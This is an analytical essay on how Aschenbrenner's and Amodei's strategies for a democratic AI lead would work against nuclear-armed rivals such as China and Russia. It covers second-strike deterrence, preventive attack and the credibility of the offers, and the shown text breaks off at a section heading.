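# How strategies for democratic AI dominance treat a nuclear-armed rival that is losing the race

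## Background: nuclear deterrence and the idea of a decisive AI lead

In 2024 two prominent figures in the American AI industry published strategies for an international race to build very powerful AI. Both wanted the United States and its democratic allies to gain a large lead, and both expected the leading side then to offer to show restraint and share the benefits if its rivals gave up the race. China is the most important rival in such a race, with Russia some way behind. Both countries have nuclear weapons, which would still work if they fell behind in AI. The strategies therefore depend on what a state does when it is losing the race but can still destroy its opponent's cities.

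The first text, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, is a series of essays published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, on a team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, until the company fired him that April. By his account, as The New Atlantis recounts in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired him because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company regarded this as a leak of sensitive information. He launched an investment fund for advanced AI alongside the essays, so he had a financial stake in their forecast.

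Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, then published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Most of the essay is about what AI might do for medicine, mental health and poor countries. Amodei describes his "entente strategy" in a few paragraphs of a section on peace and governance, and presents it as his current guess. Aschenbrenner's version offers much more to test because he gives a whole chapter to the contest with China.

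### Second-strike capability

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from some action by making it expect that the action will fail or do it more harm than good. Nuclear weapons let a weak state deter a much stronger one. The economist Thomas Schelling attributed this more to a state's ability to strike an enemy's population without first defeating its army than to the size of the explosions. The political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea as an example in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and about 7 percent of the population of the United States, and its economy is tiny compared with either country's. Before 1945, such a state would have needed a great-power protector to survive a determined attack. With a modest nuclear arsenal, it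 can deter invasion on its own, and enormous American superiority in warheads, tanks and wealth has not made North Korea give up its weapons programme.

Nuclear deterrence depends less on how many warheads a state has than on whether they would survive an attack. A state has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. A thousand missiles that an enemy can destroy in their silos may deter less than a handful that it cannot find, and they give the enemy a reason to shoot first. When two states both have second-strike capability, a first strike by either is suicidal. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, credits it with limiting great-power conflict since the late 1950s.

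Nuclear states protect their forces through redundancy, though in different ways. The United States spreads its weapons over land-based missiles in hardened silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. American voters would probably not tolerate such trucks on their own highways. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed these arrangements in an interview published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in March 2026. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that destroyed all of a rival's forces except one submarine might still lose most of its own large cities.

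Nuclear deterrence does not end rivalry between nuclear powers or rule out war between them. Fearon compares past conflicts between major powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and present ones to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited leverage over Russia on the matters Moscow cares about most, because Moscow can always raise that risk. Such an auction favours the side with more at stake. A government that believes its survival depends on the outcome will probably bid very high, and it could easily see a settlement that the winner of the AI race tried to impose as a threat to its survival.

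Lalwani and Winter-Levy distinguish three ways in which an attacker could take a rival's second-strike capability away:

1. **Find and destroy the weapons.** A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. The older literature calls it a "splendid first strike". The attacker has to know where every silo, truck and submarine is, and has to hit them at nearly the same moment, since any survivor can fire.
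2. **Disable the command network.** The weapons stay intact, but the attacker cuts or corrupts the communications through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. Fearon points out that the effect would be temporary. The attacker would have to follow up with physical strikes or topple the government before the links came back.
3. **Intercept the retaliation.** The enemy launches, and missile defences stop the warheads on the way.

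An attacker can combine strikes on launchers, missile defences and disruption of the command network. A strike that misses a few launchers leaves fewer missiles for the defences to stop, and confusion in the command network may delay the launch of those few. None of the three has to work perfectly, as long as the attacker would accept the damage that still gets through. How much damage is acceptable is a political judgement, and leaders and analysts differ on it. For some American presidents, the loss of one city would have been far too much.

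### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state that fears for its arsenal may use force first either because it believes an attack is imminent or because it expects the balance of power to worsen later. An attack made for the second reason is called preventive. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 because an oil embargo was draining its reserves and American shipbuilding would soon put its navy at a hopeless disadvantage. Its leaders did not believe that an American attack was imminent. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst who wrote another chapter in Kreps and colleagues, cites Japan's decision as a case of strategic desperation leading a state into a disastrous war.

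A pre-emptive attack is one a state makes because it believes the enemy is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai. Historians still argue over how close Egypt was to attacking. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be lawful while preventive war usually is not, although he thinks the two have a lot in common.

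He uses "preventive attack" loosely, to cover sabotage, cyberattacks and assassination as well as open war, and the looser sense fits the AI case. A state that wants to slow a rival's AI programme could attack its data centres, chip factories, power lines or models, or the people who build them, without attacking its cities. A state that has just taken the lead might also attack preventively, to keep it. The state that is behind would first have a preventive motive, while the gap is opening, and later a pre-emptive one, once it has reason to think that a disarming strike is imminent.

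### From a lead in AI to a decisive advantage

Writers on the subject use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at almost all of that work. Amodei avoids both terms and writes of "powerful AI", by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works at ten to a hundred times human speed, and runs in millions of copies that can cooperate or work separately. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

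The expectation that a small lead could become an overwhelming one starts with the idea of an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that would follow once AI systems do the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed it in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of his series, Aschenbrenner estimates that hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI would take over AI research and compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He estimates that a decade of such progress amounts to at least a hundred-thousandfold improvement.

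In the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on the race with China, Aschenbrenner describes superintelligent systems turning to weapons research and making a century's worth of technological advances in less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years in AI becomes a lead of twenty or thirty years in weapons, which is about the lead he thinks the United States had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had had time to dig in, but the ground war lasted 100 hours, and the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. Fully robotic factories could also produce drones and interceptors in the millions. If the intelligence explosion is fast enough, he thinks, a lead of months might be decisive, because months could separate AI of roughly human ability from AI well beyond it.

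The Gulf War showed that a technological lead of a few decades can destroy a conventional army with few losses to the side that holds it. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, so the war did not show that a similar lead would defeat a nuclear arsenal. Aschenbrenner supports that further claim by predicting sensors that could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones that could sabotage launchers, and thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. These predictions concern the first and third routes to disarming a nuclear power, and whether they are sound is a separate technical dispute.

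Here, a decisive advantage means a lead large enough to defeat any rival's military, including its nuclear forces, without unacceptable losses. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines "decisive strategic advantage" in nearly the same way, as the ability to incapacitate all other nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. A state could be far ahead in every conventional weapon and still lack this advantage. Amodei calls for "robust military superiority", but the phrase leaves open whether that includes the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear forces.

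An earlier step in the chain could also fail. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2024), in *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's "situational awareness"*, does not expect an intelligence explosion this decade and doubts that one will ever come. Amodei holds a middle position. He writes in a note to his essay that AI will probably help to build better AI, but with a smaller effect than people might imagine, because at some point experiments, data and the pace of the physical world limit progress more than intelligence does. If he is right, a few months' head start would matter less than Aschenbrenner thinks, and a coalition would have to hold its lead for longer before it could turn that lead into weapons, which would give a rival more time to respond. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical frictions would slow progress, but he replies that the advantage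 does not have to be godlike to be decisive.

### Four premises

The state whose behaviour the strategies have to predict can be called the losing rival. It has nuclear weapons, expects to lose the AI race, and fears that its arsenal will soon stop protecting it. What the leading coalition would propose to it is the offer. In Aschenbrenner's version the coalition promises not to interfere in the rival's affairs and shares the peaceful uses of superintelligence, and the rival accepts limits on dangerous technology. In Amodei's the rival stops competing with the democracies and receives the same benefits as everyone else. Neither author lists his assumptions, but for the offer to end the race peacefully on the coalition's terms, four things have to be true:

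1. The lead defeats the arsenal. If it does not, the rival can refuse the offer and rely on deterrence as before.
2. Both sides recognise the lead. The coalition has to know that it is strong enough to dictate terms, and a rival that does not see this has no reason to concede.
3. The rival does not attack before the lead is usable. There will be a period in which the rival can see what is coming and its weapons still work.
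4. The rival believes the offer. It has to trust promises from a coalition that will later be strong enough to break them, a difficulty that political scientists call a commitment problem.

Amodei's version could perhaps hold even if the first premise is false, since a government might accept the bargain for the medicines and economic growth alone. But the bargain also includes the threat of having to "fight a superior foe", and much of that threat is empty against a state with a secure second-strike capability.

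Each premise needs its own test, because evidence for one may not support another and may even count against it. For example, proof that superintelligence would make nuclear weapons useless would settle the first premise and help with the second, but it would also give the losing rival a strong reason to attack while it still could.

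## What Situational Awareness expects China and Russia to do

Aschenbrenner's plan is spread across two chapters of *Situational Awareness*, "The Free World Must Prevail" and "The Project", and an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released alongside the essays, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). Combined, they describe five stages. The United States secures its AI laboratories against spies, brings them into a government-led project, gains a lead of about two years, shows everyone that it is going to win, and then makes the offer.

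### From locked laboratories to a clear victory

Security comes first because Aschenbrenner thinks the American lead consists mostly of ideas. He does not think China's disadvantage in hardware will last. In the decade before he wrote, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he estimated that Huawei's AI chips were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the price. But within a few years, better American algorithms might be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, and a spy could pass on the essentials of those algorithms in an hour's phone call. It would be worse still if China stole the weights of a finished model, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because China would then have the system itself and could start its own intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner told Patel that a man accused of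 taking valuable AI code to China had got past his employer's monitoring by pasting the code into Apple Notes and exporting it as a PDF.

Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company can hold off a determined Chinese intelligence service, which is one of his main reasons for expecting a government project. In *The Project* he predicts that one will be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The government need not literally nationalise the companies, and he compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He expects Washington to change course as it did during the Covid pandemic, when officials ignored the threat until it was close and then spent more than a tenth of national income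 within weeks.

The third stage is the lead itself. Aschenbrenner's figure of two years is more an aspiration than a measurement. When Patel doubted that the gap would be so long, Aschenbrenner replied that it would be if the laboratories were locked down, because American scientists are much better, and that even six months or a year would make a huge difference. His precedent is the Manhattan Project, which was years ahead of the German effort to build an atomic bomb. Recent Chinese models are hard to reconcile with a two-year lead. La diaria's *La nueva Guerra Fría y la impunidad de las élites tecnológicas* reports that on 30 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a cheap open model that beat closed American models on some benchmarks. A few benchmark results do not, however, measure a lead in months.

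Both governments then have to recognize who is going to win. Aschenbrenner told Patel that this would require the United States to have protected its secrets and built a 100-gigawatt cluster on its own soil, which would use more than a fifth of American electricity production. China could see a cluster of that size from space, but the algorithms would be secret, and he does not explain how China would learn how good they were.

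### Why he prefers a long lead to a close race

Situational Awareness argues for a lead of two years rather than two months largely because of the risk of accidents. During an intelligence explosion, developers would not fully understand their own systems, and tests of whether the systems were trustworthy might be ambiguous. The project might have to stop for six months, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend. A country two years ahead could stop for six months and still be well in front. With a two-month lead, it would fall behind by stopping, so it would probably continue despite doubts about its systems.

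A close race would also produce new weapons faster than either side could adjust to them. Aschenbrenner describes a race in which the terms of mutually assured destruction change every few weeks and each government fears that the other is about to gain a permanent lead. Even if the United States narrowly won, the race might first bring the world close to destruction.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), points out that the argument about accidents depends on two strong assumptions. Safety work done in the last months has to be far more valuable than earlier work, and alignment has to be hard enough to need the extra time but easy enough to solve with it. If alignment turns out to be very easy or very hard, the pause gains little.

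Neither of Aschenbrenner's arguments covers what China does during the two years that the United States is ahead. A lead that is comfortable for American engineers may be intolerable to the Chinese government. The stages of the plan also conflict. If the project uses six months of its lead on a pause, China gets six months to catch up, and the American victory that is supposed to be obvious to everyone becomes less certain.

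### The terms of the offer

Aschenbrenner wants a small coalition of democracies to build superintelligence together and a much larger group of countries, including dictatorships, to share in its peaceful uses. His model for the coalition is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. His models for the larger group are the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries.

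| | Inner coalition | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Likely members | The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, NATO members and other democracies | Any other country that accepts the terms, including dictatorships |
| What they receive | A part in building superintelligence | Its peaceful benefits, and a promise that the coalition will not use it offensively against them |
| What they accept | Pooled resources and joint rules | No superintelligence projects of their own, safety commitments, and limits on technology with military uses |
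| Control over military use | A right of consent, if the coalition copies the Quebec Agreement | None |

*Situational Awareness* would offer China the same terms as the wider group, plus a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs. In the interview, Aschenbrenner adds that China could do as it liked at home and would get its "slice of the galaxy". An agreement, he says, would fix the ratio of computing power China could have, "enforced with opposing AIs or whatever". The result would be an American-led order that respected China, with a nonproliferation regime to stop other states from building the most dangerous weapons. Aschenbrenner says in *The Project* that the United States would enforce this regime if necessary.

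He does not name the ratio, but another part of the interview suggests it would be severe. Discussing American datacentres in the Gulf, he tells Patel that if a hostile government seized a quarter of the computing power, the remaining three-to-one advantage would be uncomfortably small, because the weaker side could still run the equivalent of 33 million extremely able scientists, perhaps enough to design new biological weapons. By that reasoning, China's share would have to be well below a quarter. None of the terms he lists restricts the coalition's research, so China would also have to accept that the coalition could keep improving its own systems without a comparable limit.

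The guarantee of noninterference may matter more to the Chinese leadership than any of the economic benefits, but it is also the hardest promise to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Aschenbrenner wants the democracies to win partly because a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, using surveillance, lie detection and robot police who never disobey. He writes that superintelligence will decide, among other things, whether the Chinese Communist Party survives. Yet the offer would leave the party in power and give it access to the civilian benefits. Chinese officials who read the whole series could reasonably wonder how long an American government that agreed with it would keep such a promise.

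The nuclear precedent is also weaker than Aschenbrenner suggests. He calls American leadership, with shared benefits in return for nonproliferation, the only path that has been shown to work. It worked fairly well on countries that had no bomb. But the Soviet Union built its own about four years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later recognised both the Soviet Union and China as nuclear powers. Aschenbrenner describes the result to Patel as an order with "a few great powers" at the top. For AI, he would ask China and Russia to accept the position that the treaty gave to countries without nuclear weapons.

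### Two expectations of China

Aschenbrenner expects China's leaders to accept the agreement they are offered. Once they see that they have lost, he writes in *Situational Awareness*, "they'll know their only option is to come to the table". But in the same sentence he gives a reason for making the offer, which is to avoid "last-ditch military attempts on their part to sabotage Western efforts". In his account, knowing that they cannot win could lead them either to sign or to attack.

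According to a footnote to the chapter, the leading side will for a limited time have superintelligence in its datacentres but will not yet have turned it into missile defences or swarms of drones. During that time, everyone else will have "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters." In the interview, Patel observed that a huge datacentre cannot be hidden and that a cruise missile could destroy it. Aschenbrenner agreed. If the United States were ahead but had not yet built its robot factories, he said, China would know that taking out one datacentre might stop it. "They might get desperate," he said. He thought America would have to protect its datacentres by threatening nuclear retaliation, which he called a terrible option.

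Situational Awareness recognises this danger and proposes a long lead followed by a deal. It discusses desperation as though it belonged to a close race. In the case it describes, however, China is "somewhat behind" and considers an attack because it is about to lose for good. A longer American lead would not remove that motive and could well strengthen it. A government two years behind has fewer ways to recover than one two months behind, which can still hope to catch up or steal what it lacks. It also does not need superintelligence to fire missiles at a datacentre or recruit a saboteur. How long the datacentres stay vulnerable depends mainly on how quickly the United States can turn its research into working defences. A longer lead may let it finish them before China has superintelligence of its own, but the lead would not protect it from the weapons China already has.

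The timing of the American offer also matters, and Aschenbrenner is vague about it. If the United States waits until its new defences work, China can do little harm, but the offer comes too late to prevent the attack it was meant to prevent. If the United States makes the offer earlier, when the laboratories are secure and the great cluster is running, China can still strike, so it would have to choose American promises over its last chance to stop the project. Aschenbrenner probably means the earlier date. The conditions he gives Patel for a clear victory include a cluster and guarded secrets but no finished weapons, and he would hardly worry about last-ditch attacks if they could no longer succeed. Peace then depends on whether China finds the offer attractive and believes it. When Patel asked whether such a promise could be credible, Aschenbrenner said that AIs would help to enforce it,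 and they did not pursue the question.

If the United States were in the position Aschenbrenner describes, Mowshowitz writes, the deal would be less necessary, unless China would otherwise launch "a desperation war". He also thinks Aschenbrenner wrongly assumes that China sees its interests as an American strategist would. A deal that confirmed American supremacy would humiliate Beijing and require it to trust Washington in many ways. Even so, Mowshowitz would want to try the offer if the United States ever got that far.

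A historical example that Aschenbrenner gives near the end of the interview supports the darker expectation. He says that German leaders in the Second World War knew they could not compete with American industry in a long war, so their only path to victory was to make the war short. He applies this to the possibility that the United States is now the weaker industrial power, since China builds around 200 times as many ships. He does not apply it to a China that is losing the AI race, but the reasoning carries over easily. Japan's leaders reasoned the same way when they gambled on attacking Pearl Harbor.

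Some of Aschenbrenner's other advice could make a Chinese attack more tempting. He told Patel that the United States needs to be working on "a Stuxnet for the Chinese project", referring to the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Sabotage might preserve the American lead, but it would give China less reason to believe an American guarantee of noninterference. *The AI guys meet national security* (2024), a critique written a week after *Situational Awareness* was published, argues that if the first country to reach superintelligence becomes immune to nuclear attack, as Aschenbrenner predicts, this "rules in a first strike". Chinese planners could draw the same conclusion, whatever the United States promised about offensive use.

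Aschenbrenner told Patel that he can follow German politics from the newspapers but finds China "impenetrable" and has no real sense of how its elites see the world. His forecast that Beijing will negotiate is therefore a deduction about what a government in its position ought to do, and he cites no Chinese doctrine, official statement or past crisis to support it. The expectation of a last-ditch attack is also a deduction, but he describes the opportunity and motive in some detail.

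### Russia

Russia hardly appears as a party to the bargain. The chapter on the race mentions that Putin is "on the march in Eastern Europe". In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner lists Russia with North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups among the actors that the United States must stop from using superintelligence to develop weapons and "hold the world hostage". He tells Patel that American laboratories need security good enough to keep Russia out even if China is not a threat. Russia's computing clusters would be smaller but could still be enough to design biological weapons and swarms of mosquito-sized drones.

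*Situational Awareness* treats Russia as a proliferation problem. Unlike Iran or a terrorist group, though, Russia already has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and could threaten the world without any help from AI. Aschenbrenner says almost nothing about that arsenal in particular. If he is right that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrents in general, Russia would be a losing rival even though it was never a serious contender in the AI race, because it would lose much of what still makes it a great power.

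The offer goes to China "and other adversaries", so it presumably includes Russia. But Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting acceptance fits Russia badly. He expects China to negotiate when it realises that it will not win, whereas Russia may never have expected to win. Russia's leaders would compare the offer with the protection that their missiles give them now, and they might decide at a different time from China's. An American settlement with China would not resolve anything with Russia, and Aschenbrenner does not consider that one might accept the offer while the other attacks.

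In the interview, Aschenbrenner says of the first uses of superintelligence that the government will have to prevent the spread of new weapons and "maintain mutually assured destruction with North Korea, Russia, and China". This seems to conflict with his claim elsewhere that a lead of a couple of years would end mutual destruction by letting the United States disarm its rivals. He may only mean that America must keep its own ability to retaliate while new weapons appear. *The Project* supports this reading, since it mentions stealthy drones that could attack the American deterrent. Or he may want to leave the rivals' deterrents in place, at least at first. The offer would then frighten Moscow much less, but the United States could not dictate its terms. He does not say which he means, and the difference probably matters more to Russia than anything else in the plan.

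### Forecasts, recommendations and events since 2024

Aschenbrenner's main claim in *The Project*, which he calls "not normative, but descriptive", is that the government will take charge of superintelligence in some form, whether or not people like it. He also forecasts that Beijing will make an all-out effort once it understands what is at stake, that Chinese spies will target the American laboratories, and that superintelligence will arrive by about 2030. He recommends securing the laboratories, starting the project early, keeping the big clusters in democracies, preserving a long lead and making China the offer. The last recommendation depends on another forecast, that China will accept.

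In June 2024, Aschenbrenner thought his own plan would probably fail at its first stage, locking down the secrets. He told Patel that they "probably won't be locked down" and that "we're probably going to live in the bad world", yet he also said that a deal with China is possible only if they are. He offers the plan as the best course available, and his fallback is much less developed. He rejects an early treaty because either side could break out of it too easily, which leaves the close race that he regards as the greatest danger humanity has faced.

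Some of Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have fared badly. The review *Leopold Aschenbrenner: Situational Awareness Two Years On* (2026) counts eight of his predictions about technology and infrastructure as confirmed by May 2026 and eight others as falsified. The falsified predictions include a voluntary merger of the laboratories, trillions of dollars from Congress, a coalition of democracies and tighter export controls. Part of that verdict is premature, since he expected the government project in 2027 or 2028. But the falsified predictions are mostly about governments, and the offer to China depends on governments at every stage. Even if he is right about the speed of AI progress, there may be no coalition able to make the offer.

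Events have also complicated his picture of China as a country that will race as hard as it can once it recognizes how much AI matters. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites evidence that American talk of a race misreads China's priorities for AI, and notes that some of those who promote it want government contracts or looser regulation. Jacques Thibodeau, in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AI of roughly human ability but not yet in superintelligence. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. Days later Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The Chinese account of their meeting gives little detail, and the *Qiushi* article did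 not call for slowing down, so none of this shows that Beijing has decided against a race. It does suggest that Chinese officials can worry about losing control of AI as well as losing to the United States. Aschenbrenner allowed for such fears when he told Patel that both sides would be "very scared", but he expected a deal only after one side had clearly won.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that the series was his current best guess and warned against clinging to a published position. He has not withdrawn or amended the plan for China in any widely known statement since. He discussed the essays at Stanford in September 2024, in what a reading list from Aalborg University calls a "more measured discussion", and since then he has been publicly known mainly for his investment fund. When Philipp Dubach assessed his views in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* in May 2026, the statements he examined still came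 from the 2024 essays and the interview with Patel.

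## What the entente strategy expects, and how Amodei's position has developed

Aschenbrenner expects China to negotiate once it sees that it has lost the race, whereas Amodei expects a slower surrender, after much of the world has joined the winning side. Amodei makes this argument in the "Peace and governance" section of *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks AI will naturally tend to improve health and reduce poverty, but sees no strong reason why it should favour peace or democracy. It can help either side in a conflict, and better surveillance and propaganda may be especially useful to dictators. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to protect themselves and to prevent human rights abuses in authoritarian countries.

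### The carrot and the stick

The coalition would first secure its supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to the same hardware. Amodei wants this to give the democracies a clear advantage, even if only a temporary one.

Under the entente strategy, a coalition of democracies would use its lead in AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and to offer more and more countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI (the carrot) in return for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace. As the coalition grew, its worst adversaries would lose partners and fall further behind. Eventually they would be better off accepting the same bargain as everyone else, giving up the competition to receive the benefits and avoid a war with a stronger enemy.

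Each country that joins makes membership a little more valuable and isolation a little more damaging, so the bargain does not depend on the adversary recognising defeat at a single moment. A government that held out would watch its neighbours get new medicines and faster growth while it lost allies.

Amodei hopes the result would be an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. He could make more of this precedent, because a state with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads lost a long contest without using them. But a rival losing the AI race would fear that the United States was about to make its arsenal useless. Nobody in Moscow had to fear that in 1991, when the Soviet arsenal still worked and Russia inherited it.

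Amodei also expects the contest to continue inside authoritarian countries, where democracies could use better AI to counter propaganda and provide information services that dictators cannot block. He imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, that has superhuman skill at organising opposition. Amodei sees this as free information, but a ruling party that depends on censorship would probably see it as an attempt to overthrow the party.

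The strategy's name seems to come from RAND, the American research institute. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark attributes the word to both RAND and Amodei, and reports that other supporters privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". "Entente" is French for an understanding, and diplomats have long used it for a partnership looser than a formal alliance. The best-known example is the grouping of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War.

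### Isolation and the missing arsenal

In his account of the strategy, Amodei does not mention that China and Russia have nuclear weapons. His only nuclear reference is to Atoms for Peace, which concerned civilian technology. He expects hostility, since he wants the democracies to be strong enough that autocracies cannot undermine, conquer or sabotage them. But he assumes that strength will hold it off, and he does not consider what an adversary might do before the coalition is that strong.

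Amodei also does not estimate how long the period of isolation would last, or when the adversary would notice that its military position was failing as well as its economic one. The pressure would start early, when the coalition denied the adversary chips, but the coalition would gain military superiority only after it had turned its AI into weapons. In the meantime, the adversary would have growing reasons for resentment and would still have a working nuclear arsenal.

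Nuclear-armed North Korea has gone without most of the benefits of world trade for decades and still has not accepted the terms it has been offered. China would be much harder to isolate, because so many countries depend on trade with it. Amodei could reply that a cure for a common cancer is a stronger inducement than anything diplomats have offered Pyongyang. This may well be true for the population, but the leaders would have to weigh it against their own survival in office.

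### The two proposals compared

| | Aschenbrenner | Amodei in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the offer first | China and other adversaries receive it when they can see that they have lost, alongside a wider group of countries | Countries willing to support the coalition come first, and its worst adversaries accept last |
| Noninterference | The coalition promises it to China | He makes no such promise and ties the benefits to support for promoting democracy |
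| Political end for autocracies | They remain in power within an American-led order | They face growing internal pressure to become democracies |
| The danger period | Rivals have a strong incentive to attack datacentres before new defences exist | Adversaries become more isolated, with no stated crisis |

Amodei is more open than Aschenbrenner about what he wants for autocracies. His terms fit better with his reasons for wanting democracies to win than Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference does. But promoting democracy might itself make the offer unacceptable to autocracies.

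The order in which countries join also affects the danger. Amodei's plan has the advantage of starting with governments that have little reason to fight the coalition, and their experience might show China that the benefits are real and that the coalition keeps its word. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, China would have to judge the offer without such a record. But if Amodei's coalition builds up its military lead while other countries are joining, China may decide to resist before they have all joined.

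In 2024, Amodei expected AI to improve itself at a moderate pace, which made a slow diplomatic campaign at least plausible. His view of that pace has changed a great deal since then.

### Chips, and a lead that could last

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and Amodei responded with the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He predicted that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, both countries would have such systems, which he called a bipolar world. He doubted that it would stay balanced, because China might put more of its talent and industry into military uses. If export controls kept the chips from China, the world would be unipolar, at least for a time. The United States and its allies might then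 turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to build better AI.

Amodei added that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the benefits of AI in science and medicine. The 2024 essay also offered AI's benefits as an incentive, and it described a point at which the adversary accepts the bargain. The DeepSeek essay is about gaining the lead and describes no such point.

In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, Amodei gave two reasons for staying ahead. He did not think authoritarian governments would use powerful AI well, and he thought the United States would be caught in a "racing dynamic" if it had no lead. Like Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead, these reasons concern how the leader would behave, not what a desperate rival might do.

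### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

Amodei first discussed nuclear deterrence in any detail in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), as one of several possible objections to his fears about authoritarian AI. The objection is that a country with nuclear weapons could deter an invasion by millions of AI-controlled drones by threatening a nuclear response. Amodei is "not totally sure" that the threat would still work against a country of geniuses in a datacentre.

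Amodei suggests three ways powerful AI might defeat a nuclear deterrent: it might find nuclear submarines so that an attacker could strike them, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. The last two would disrupt the command network but leave the weapons intact. He gives no technical argument that any of these methods would succeed. He concedes that they may not be feasible, but says the stakes are too high to count on their failing.

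An aggressor might also get around a country's nuclear deterrent without disabling the weapons. If it took over the country with surveillance and propaganda, there might never be a clear moment when a nuclear response made sense. In a footnote, Amodei adds that an attacker might call the defender's bluff. A drone swarm might be able to conquer a democracy and still seem less terrible than a nuclear attack, so the democracy's leaders might hesitate to use nuclear weapons.

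When Amodei discusses nuclear deterrence, he mainly means the democracies' own. He writes of whether "we'd be willing" to use nuclear weapons, and he advises nuclear-armed democracies to make their forces more secure. But his reasoning applies equally to their rivals. If powerful AI can find American submarines, it can probably find Chinese and Russian ones, and Amodei wants the democracies to have the most powerful AI. His advice would also make sense for China, which could follow it by building more warheads or preparing to launch them sooner.

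Amodei comes closest to this problem in the last sentence of the same footnote. He writes that if countries disagree about how well deterrence works in the age of AI, this might change the "game theory of nuclear conflict in a destabilizing manner". That could describe a China that thinks its nuclear arsenal is about to stop deterring attack, or an American government that wrongly thinks it already has. He does not develop the point, and his main recommendations would make China more likely to have this fear. He wants to cut China off from chips, help democracies "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, and have democratic intelligence services use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

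A stable balance between the two sides would not satisfy Amodei either. Even if several powers had equally capable AI and none could overpower the others, he fears that each autocracy could repress its own people for good. During the Cold War, mutual deterrence kept the peace partly because each superpower tolerated the other's political system. Amodei mentions a "stronger version" of his position, in which people cannot accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. He presents this as a possible view without fully committing to it, but that reservation might not reassure Chinese officials.

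Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found Amodei's essay "entirely consistent" with his earlier statements and work. That is true of the strategy, but Amodei now worries much more about a runaway lead. He thinks each generation of AI could help design the next until nobody could catch the leader, and that AI may be only a year or two from building its own successor. This is closer to Aschenbrenner's view than Amodei's 2024 position was. If he is right, the lead is more valuable and there is less time for gradual persuasion.

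### A coalition that everyone could join

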